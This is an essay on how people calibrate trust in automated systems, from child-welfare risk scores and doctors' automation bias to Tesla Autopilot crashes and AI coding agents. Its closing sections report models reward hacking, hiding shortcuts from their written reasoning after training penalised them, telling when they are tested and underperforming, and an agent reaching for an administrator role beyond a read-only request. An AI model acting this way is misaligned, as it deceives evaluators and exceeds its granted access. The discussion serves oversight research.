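Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county, which provides better evidence about what happens to children. Screening teams heard the full allegation before one member looked up the score. Giving teams access to the tool cut children's hospital admissions for injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29%, without changing the overall rate of investigation. The trial shows that people can use such a score well, but it didn't test what they do when the score is faulty.

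Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western US whose software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families but not of higher-risk ones. The effects faded over time. Staff may have learned the tool's limits, which would be calibration, or they may simply have returned to their old routines.

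*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to show that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match the score. These criticisms may be fair, but a caseworker who applies them to every disagreement will dismiss correct scores along with faulty ones.

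Later research on Allegheny County has focused on race. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports before the county adopted the tool, and 62% and 53% afterwards, so the gap stayed at nine points. If the county had investigated the same number of families strictly in order of their displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, however, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) found that the tool reduced racial disparities, both in screening and in how often the county removed children from home. The tool may also have changed since the fault. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes it as predicting only whether a child will enter foster care within two years, and does not mention repeat reports.

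### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, conducted between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional sources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

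Reviewers scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which advice the doctor had received. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did no harm on the three patients with correct advice, the loss on the three with wrong advice was about 28 points. Doctors with error-free advice also named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

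The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, but it probably has a second cause. The comparison group received correct advice on all six patients, which may have raised their scores. A doctor in the other group who spotted all three errors would still have had correct advice on only three patients, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the difference came from wrong advice misleading doctors.

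*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides a more direct measure by comparing 46 doctors' unaided answers with those they gave after seeing a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but they also gave up their own correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

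Doctors were much more likely to follow advice that came with a supporting citation. They adopted right advice 77% of the time when it had a citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. But they also replaced their own right answers with wrong advice 65% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 8% when it didn't. The gap between the rates for right and wrong advice was smaller with citations (12 percentage points) than without (26). Citations may not explain all of this, because the answers with and without them may have differed in other ways.

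### Why the results differ

The contrast arises partly because the studies measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether screeners treated wrong scores differently from right ones, while the trial in Pakistan tested whether wrong advice lowered doctors' scores. People can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The 46 doctors followed right advice more often than wrong advice, yet wrong advice still reduced the number of answers they got right by more than a third. Nobody can say how much the faulty scores harmed screeners' decisions, because no other screeners judged the same families with the correct scores.

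The doctors in Pakistan could ignore ChatGPT altogether, so freedom to disagree doesn't explain the difference. Experience helps people reject bad advice, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports detailed results from the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned earlier. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

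A more likely explanation is the kind of advice each group received. A screener who sees a score of 14 still has to consider the call and the records to decide what to do, whereas a doctor can adopt a diagnosis from ChatGPT as it stands. The screeners could also see information that the faulty score had left out. The doctors had reference sources, but to find an error they might have had to work out the diagnosis themselves, with an average of twelve and a half minutes per patient. As Fok and Weld's account would predict, people are less likely to catch an error when checking an answer takes as much work as producing one.

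Allegheny County's screeners had heard the allegation before they saw the score, and that order may have mattered too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study, led by Orson Xu, of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. When the tool was wrong and explained its reasoning, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. But even the physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement.

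*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, gave some doctors a second opinion on the AI's advice. In the trial, 72 doctors trained in using AI each diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. These doctors scored significantly higher, though the trial did not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the ratings. Like the records in Allegheny County, the ratings came from a source that did not share the planted errors. They may be less useful against ChatGPT's own mistakes, because other language models could make the same ones.

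## Tesla Autopilot and what drivers believed it could do

Call screeners and doctors could take minutes to check a doubtful score or diagnosis, but a driver supervising a car that steers itself may have only seconds and must notice the problem without being prompted. Tesla's Autopilot put the drivers of about two million US cars in this position. A federal regulator, a state licensing agency and a jury have since examined the results.

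### What Autopilot did and what it required

Autopilot combined two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and slowed the car for vehicles ahead, and Autosteer kept it in its lane. Tesla classed Autopilot as Level 2 on SAE International's scale of driving automation. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when necessary.

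Tesla repeatedly warned drivers about the limits of Autosteer. A pre-trial ruling in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), describes the warnings. Drivers had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen while parked, and each time they engaged it they saw a message to keep their hands on the wheel. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

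A Tesla commercial stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2016 that the car would use radar to detect almost anything large or dense and brake for it. In April 2019 he predicted that by the end of 2020, at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe, though he expected Autopilot to need hands-on-wheel checks for at least another six months.

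Trust that comes from a name or a commercial fails the causal test of warranted trust, because it would stay the same if the software got worse. It is hard to say how many drivers took the name literally. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. This figure may understate the problem, since a driver can know she has to supervise the car and still expect it to brake for a parked truck.

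### What the crashes had in common

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. It sorts the other 467 into three types.

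| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and for less than two seconds in only eight. Among 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

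These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, so the checks did not ensure that they were watching. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use very freely. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Most of the other systems had words such as "assist" in their names, whereas "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control. NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" existed between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

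The evidence about what Autopilot could do is stronger than the evidence about what drivers believed it could do. Investigators could measure what the car failed to do, but they inferred drivers' expectations largely from the design and from how drivers behaved before crashes. Inattention doesn't prove that a driver trusted Autopilot, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars, which they don't expect to brake for them. The crashes show that the design let drivers stay inattentive long enough for people to be killed, but they can't show how common excessive trust was, because a sample of crashes leaves out every driver who was watching and braked in time.

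### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's conclusions, as Quartz reported, but in December 2023 it recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot to add controls and alerts. A letter to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists five changes:

- On some models, attention warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.
- Attention checks became stricter just after a driver engaged Autopilot.
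- They also became stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- Drivers could choose a setting under which overriding the steering by accident also turned off cruise control, so that the car slowed noticeably.

Most of these changes are meant to make drivers pay attention whatever they believe about the car. That can prevent crashes without calibrating trust, since a driver who has to watch the road is safer even if he still thinks watching is pointless. None of the changes confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

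On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference in when the warnings began. The setting for accidental overrides was also off by default in recalled cars, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again while driving. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told Fortune (2024) that he found it hard to believe that much analysis had shown the changes would improve safety.

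The 20 crashes don't show whether the recall worked. They occurred over about four months, or about five a month, while NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year or so to August 2023, around 17 a month. But the later count was preliminary, and nobody can tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing how many miles the updated cars had covered. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the update was effective, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

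### Why a record without failures misleads

Drivers also learn from the car itself, and here honest experience can do as much damage as advertising. Suppose a system needs rescue by its driver once in 5,000 miles on average, and that the danger is the same on every mile. The chance that a driver covers *m* miles without seeing a failure is

(1 − 1/5,000)*ᵐ*

About 82% of drivers who have gone 1,000 miles have never seen the system fail. Most of the others have seen one failure and may think the system is worse than it is.

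| Miles driven | Chance of no failure if rescue is needed once in 5,000 miles | Once in 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 15,000 | 5% | 74% |

A thousand miles without a failure is very little evidence that a car is reliable, though it can feel like a lot. Suppose a driver starts out thinking it equally likely that she will have to intervene once in 5,000 miles or once in 100,000. After 1,000 miles without a failure, she should raise her estimate that she has the better system from 50% to only about 55%. If she now feels sure of it, she has drawn too strong a conclusion from real experience.

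The same system is far too unreliable to leave unsupervised. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with it will need to intervene about 2.4 times a year. If she looks away for a tenth of those miles, at random, she will miss a necessary intervention about once every four years, and any of those misses could involve a pedestrian. Improving the system tenfold would make such misses rarer, but it would also give drivers even less chance to discover that they can happen. According to the court's account of the evidence in the Florida case, the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged that drivers may become complacent because a system seems so reliable.

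Real failures are not spread evenly over miles, which makes a clean record even more misleading. A driver learns little from ten thousand motorway miles about how the system handles a junction on a country road. Careful drivers also miss some of the evidence, because a driver who brakes early for a stopped car never finds out whether the system would have stopped. She may remember the system as having worked perfectly on that trip.

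### Tesla's safety figures

The record of a whole fleet can reveal failures that one driver is unlikely to see. Tesla published a safety report that, according to the court, purported to show that cars using Autopilot were far safer than cars without it. Musk had claimed in 2016 that Autopilot was already safer than human drivers. The 467 crashes in NHTSA's investigation do not refute his claim, because Autopilot could have prevented more crashes than it caused, and the investigators did not calculate what would have happened without it.

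Tesla's figures don't settle the matter either, because the company generally reports miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar safety device fired. NHTSA points out that Tesla learns of few other crashes, and that it can miss severe ones if the car has no signal or the crash damages its antenna. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record, so comparing one fleet's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make an average fleet look more than five times as safe as other cars.

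Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot avoids that mismatch, but people use Autopilot on different roads. Suppose cars crash once per four million miles on highways and once per million elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference on either. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 40% of other miles are on highways, cars will crash once per 3.1 million miles with Autopilot and once per 1.4 million without it. Autopilot would look more than twice as safe despite having no effect. A fair comparison would have to match the roads, drivers, weather and age of the cars.

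Even a fair comparison of crash rates would measure the car and its driver together. A low crash rate may mean that Autopilot seldom errs, or that drivers usually catch its errors. A driver deciding whether she can look away needs to know how often the car would have crashed if no one had intervened, but crash counts leave out the crashes that drivers prevented.

### California's case against the names

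The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla in November 2023 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The second was a more advanced package that also required supervision. Tesla's website had said the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

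Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also invoked its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The first argument concerns whether it was fair for the DMV to act so late and has no bearing on what drivers understood.

An administrative judge found that Tesla's name "Autopilot" followed an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings on the names of both Tesla driver-assistance packages but softened the proposed 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" and had already renamed the other package "Full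 Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla complied and kept its licences, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had gone further in January by discontinuing Autopilot in the US, according to Electrek. But Tesla is suing to overturn the ruling. It argues in its complaint that the department never proved consumers had been misled into thinking the cars could drive unsupervised, according to EVMagz. The suit appears to be undecided.

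That argument shows a gap in the evidence. A name can be legally misleading because of what it suggests, but to show that it raised trust, researchers would have to give comparable people different names for the same system and measure what they expected of it. In the Florida lawsuit, the victims' own expert, Mary Cummings, acknowledged that she had no scientific study or data showing that the name confused users.

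The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Tesla buyers could not pursue their claims over "Full Self-Driving" as a class action. It found no proof that they had all seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

### The crash at Key Largo

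On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S towards a junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He had pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph, overriding a limit of 45, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

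The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. About a minute earlier, a visual alert had warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

McGee testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road and stop at signs, but that he also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. These beliefs are compatible, because a driver can be warned that he is responsible without learning what the car will do. In its messages, Tesla told drivers their duty clearly enough, but gave them no idea how often the car would fail if they neglected that duty.

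His testimony about what he expected came after the crash, when he had reason to blame the car, but his earlier behaviour supports it. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot engaged. He may even have learned from these lockouts that inattention led only to a brief stop. He had bought the car to help with a 100-mile drive, and ten such trips would have covered the 1,000 miles in the earlier example.

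His trust is harder to blame on advertising. McGee said his beliefs came from information on the car, and he had probably watched videos, including one of people driving hands-free. He did not think Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. The victims' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. But *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom held that his carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She let the jury consider whether the warnings were inadequate, since drivers might struggle to find the risks in a manual on a touchscreen.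 The jury could also consider whether the design was defective because drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not built for, a theory that Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who was not a defendant in the trial, responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

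The three bodies therefore found different faults. NHTSA blamed a design that did too little to prevent foreseeable misuse, and California blamed Tesla's claims about the product, whether or not anyone crashed. The Florida jury divided the blame between Tesla's product and the driver's conduct. It did not decide whether Tesla's marketing was negligently false, because Bloom had dismissed that claim before trial. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, explains that Tesla owed the victims no direct duty that could support the claim. The victims were bystanders, and the person who had trusted the car was McGee, its driver.

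Musk's statements still came up at the trial, and Tesla complained afterwards that they had misled the jury, according to Electrek. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group supporting Tesla, argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

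## Trusting AI agents on their track record

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and correcting its own code. Unlike a driver using Autopilot, who has to watch the road the whole time, someone who gives an agent a programming job can leave the room. The user either approves each action, which can mean hundreds of decisions a day, or lets the agent work and reviews the result.

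An agent's record on short tasks is weak evidence of how it will perform on long ones, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it will complete 82% of 20-step tasks without an error but only 13% of 200-step tasks. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so the drop is less steep. Reviewing only the finished work can also miss harm done along the way. A program may run perfectly even though the agent deleted something important while writing it.

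How much an agent does before asking the user is partly a choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide on an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Users also adjust its autonomy through their settings, which show how much they trust the agent.

### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Blockchain News reports that experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does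 between one instruction and the next.

According to Anthropic, experienced users interrupt more often because they stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. That would mean users had learned to supervise differently, but some of the increase comes from turning off permission requests. A user who is asked to approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission. Once she has turned the requests off, she has to interrupt the agent instead, so the higher rate doesn't show that she catches more mistakes.

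The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of experience from other factors. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and those who got poor results may have quit long before reaching 750 sessions. Later sessions also tended to use newer models, so some of the extra trust may have been a response to better performance.

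Figures from Anthropic's own staff fit that last possibility. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Trust rose with performance, as it should, but the same would have happened if staff had relaxed while the models happened to improve.

The longest turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people extend trust gradually and that the models could already do more than users allowed. This is only partly good for calibration, because well-calibrated trust should rise suddenly when a new model is suddenly better, at least once users have had time to notice. However, the measure covers only the longest turn in a thousand, and the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

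### What people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence on complacency. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence of complacency, because if one command in a thousand were harmful, a user who caught every one would still approve 99.9%. Anthropic therefore had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

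A run of harmless requests seems to have led testers to stop reading them. But the testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and Jacovi and Miller would doubt that trust was involved. Testers who click through quickly also see more requests, so the group that reached the later requests may have had a larger share of careless people to begin with. We also can't infer the effect of months of experience from a decline in reading within one session.

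Users were much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Some probably did so because they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Still, users can sensibly save their attention for a few important decisions, provided they can see the danger when they make them. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A plan to set up billing access could have looked harmless.

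By June 2026, nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A standing rule fails the causal test of warranted trust because it stays the same when the model changes.

Anthropic has since changed the default for most individual users and teams so that a separate automated system checks each action and blocks risky ones. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, regardless of session length. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and the figures exclude unflagged sessions, so they don't give the rate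 of harm in either mode. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. Users now have to calibrate their trust in the checker as well as the agent, and Anthropic recommends that they continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

To tell learning from complacency, researchers would need to know which of the agent's actions were mistakes. They could plant mistakes at random moments in the work of new and experienced users who had agreed to take part, then record how many good and bad actions each group stopped. Users who had learned would be better at telling good actions from bad, while complacent users would stop fewer of both. Researchers could also run the causal test by switching some participants to a weaker model without saying when, to see whether they went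 back to checking. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so the trial could be short.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also misjudge an agent's record because they misremember how much it helped. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to cut their time on the tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

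The slowdown finding applies to the AI tools of early 2025. Even then, METR (2025) suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not hold in general, and thought the more reliable lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Doing the work themselves, in code they knew well, barely changed the developers' estimate.

METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

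| Developers | Trial | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by then and that the true effect was larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. So the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI may have helped most, and developers' trust in the tools had made it harder to find out whether that trust was justified.

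Surveys are a tempting substitute now that trials are harder to run. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. They estimated that AI had made them 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although the trial under way then was finding a slowdown among a different group. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. The sample was far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

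### What current tests measure

Formal tests avoid the problem of memory. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

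Agents have become much more capable, but a 27-hour time horizon allows the model to fail half the time on tasks of that length, so a user cannot hand over 27 hours of work and rely on the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need far less time.

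Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human completion times barely changed the doubling time, but that a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons themselves. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizon estimates, but a user deciding what to delegate needs to know the horizon.

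Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability, and employees give AI different tasks from the ones testers choose. But we would expect a large gap if real work depends on context that the tests leave out.

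### When a good record is weak evidence

An agent's track record can be accurate and still mislead when the work changes. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of routine tasks and 60% of difficult ones. A user who gives it nine routine tasks for every difficult one will see it succeed 91.5% of the time. If this leads her to trust it more and give it as many difficult tasks as routine ones, its success rate will fall to 77.5%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

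A track record is even harder to apply to entirely new kinds of task, because there are no earlier results to reweight. METR's latest tests included some tasks that called for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Someone who had seen the same models succeed at long programming tasks might have expected them to do better. An earlier METR note says the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizons, ahead of any choice of statistical method.

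Rare, severe failures are as easy to miss here as they were for drivers. If an agent has a chance *q* of a disaster in each session, a rule of thumb is that after *n* clean sessions a person can be 95% confident only that

*q* < 3/*n*

After 750 clean sessions, the risk of a disaster in any one session could still be as high as one in 250. To be equally sure that it is below one in 10,000, she would need 30,000 clean sessions, which would take more than 16 years at five a day. A company can collect that many in hours, but its users depend on it to recognise and report any disasters.

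No user will get 16 years with the same model, because developers replace their models every few months. A bad record goes out of date as quickly as a good one. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. Still avoiding agents because of the trial in early 2025 is a similar mistake to trusting a new model because the old one was good.

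The old record still has some value, because successive models from one company have much in common. A user can include it but give it less weight. Suppose an agent succeeded at 190 of 200 tasks, and its replacement has succeeded at 6 of 10. If the user counts the old results in full, her estimate for the new model is 196 out of 210, or 93%. If she counts each old result as a tenth of a new one, her estimate is 25 out of 30, or 83%, and the new results can soon outweigh the old. The right weight depends on how different the models are, which users seldom know.

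Outside experts can't always supply the missing evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports its best-known result, though the cause of the acceleration is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could at least disclose the redactions, whereas the vendor's customers in the earlier example saw the passes and never learned about the failures.

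Test results are weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility and on deliberate underperformance. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that models that can tell one kind of training from another may learn to respect safety rules only in some settings.

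Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can tell when they are being tested. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 90% chance of being safe, and uses a test that safe models pass 99% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise her estimate to 98%. Now suppose an unsafe model can identify three quarters of such tests and behaves well in all of them. It will pass 80% of the time, so a pass should raise her estimate only to 92%. If it could identify every test, a pass would give her no reason to trust the model more.

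### A reassuring signal that became less informative

Evaluators can check a model's results and also read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the model has taken a shortcut, such as satisfying an automatic check without doing the task properly, the shortcut often appears in that reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already shown that such reasoning can be incomplete. An accident during training at Google shows how it can also become less complete while appearing to improve.

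*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out Google's approach to the safety of its newest model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller safety report's figures for a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

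An example with 1,000 solutions shows how this affects someone who relies on the reasoning. Suppose 100 solutions initially contain a shortcut, that number then rises by 26%, and the reasoning never mentions a shortcut the model didn't take.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a shortcut | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcut not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
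| Chance of a shortcut when the reasoning mentions none | 1.2% | 5.0% |

A solution with clean reasoning is now four times as likely to contain a shortcut as it was at the start. Readers' trust in such solutions was about right then and should now be lower. But a reader who counted mentions would think the model had improved slightly, and one who counted suspicious words would think it had improved a great deal, so both would see reason to trust it more.

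The run was not part of any production model, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts. In a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, though it comes from one pair of runs. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. For anyone judging a model by such a signal, it matters whether training has rewarded the behaviour or only its appearance.

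### How much to rely on a record

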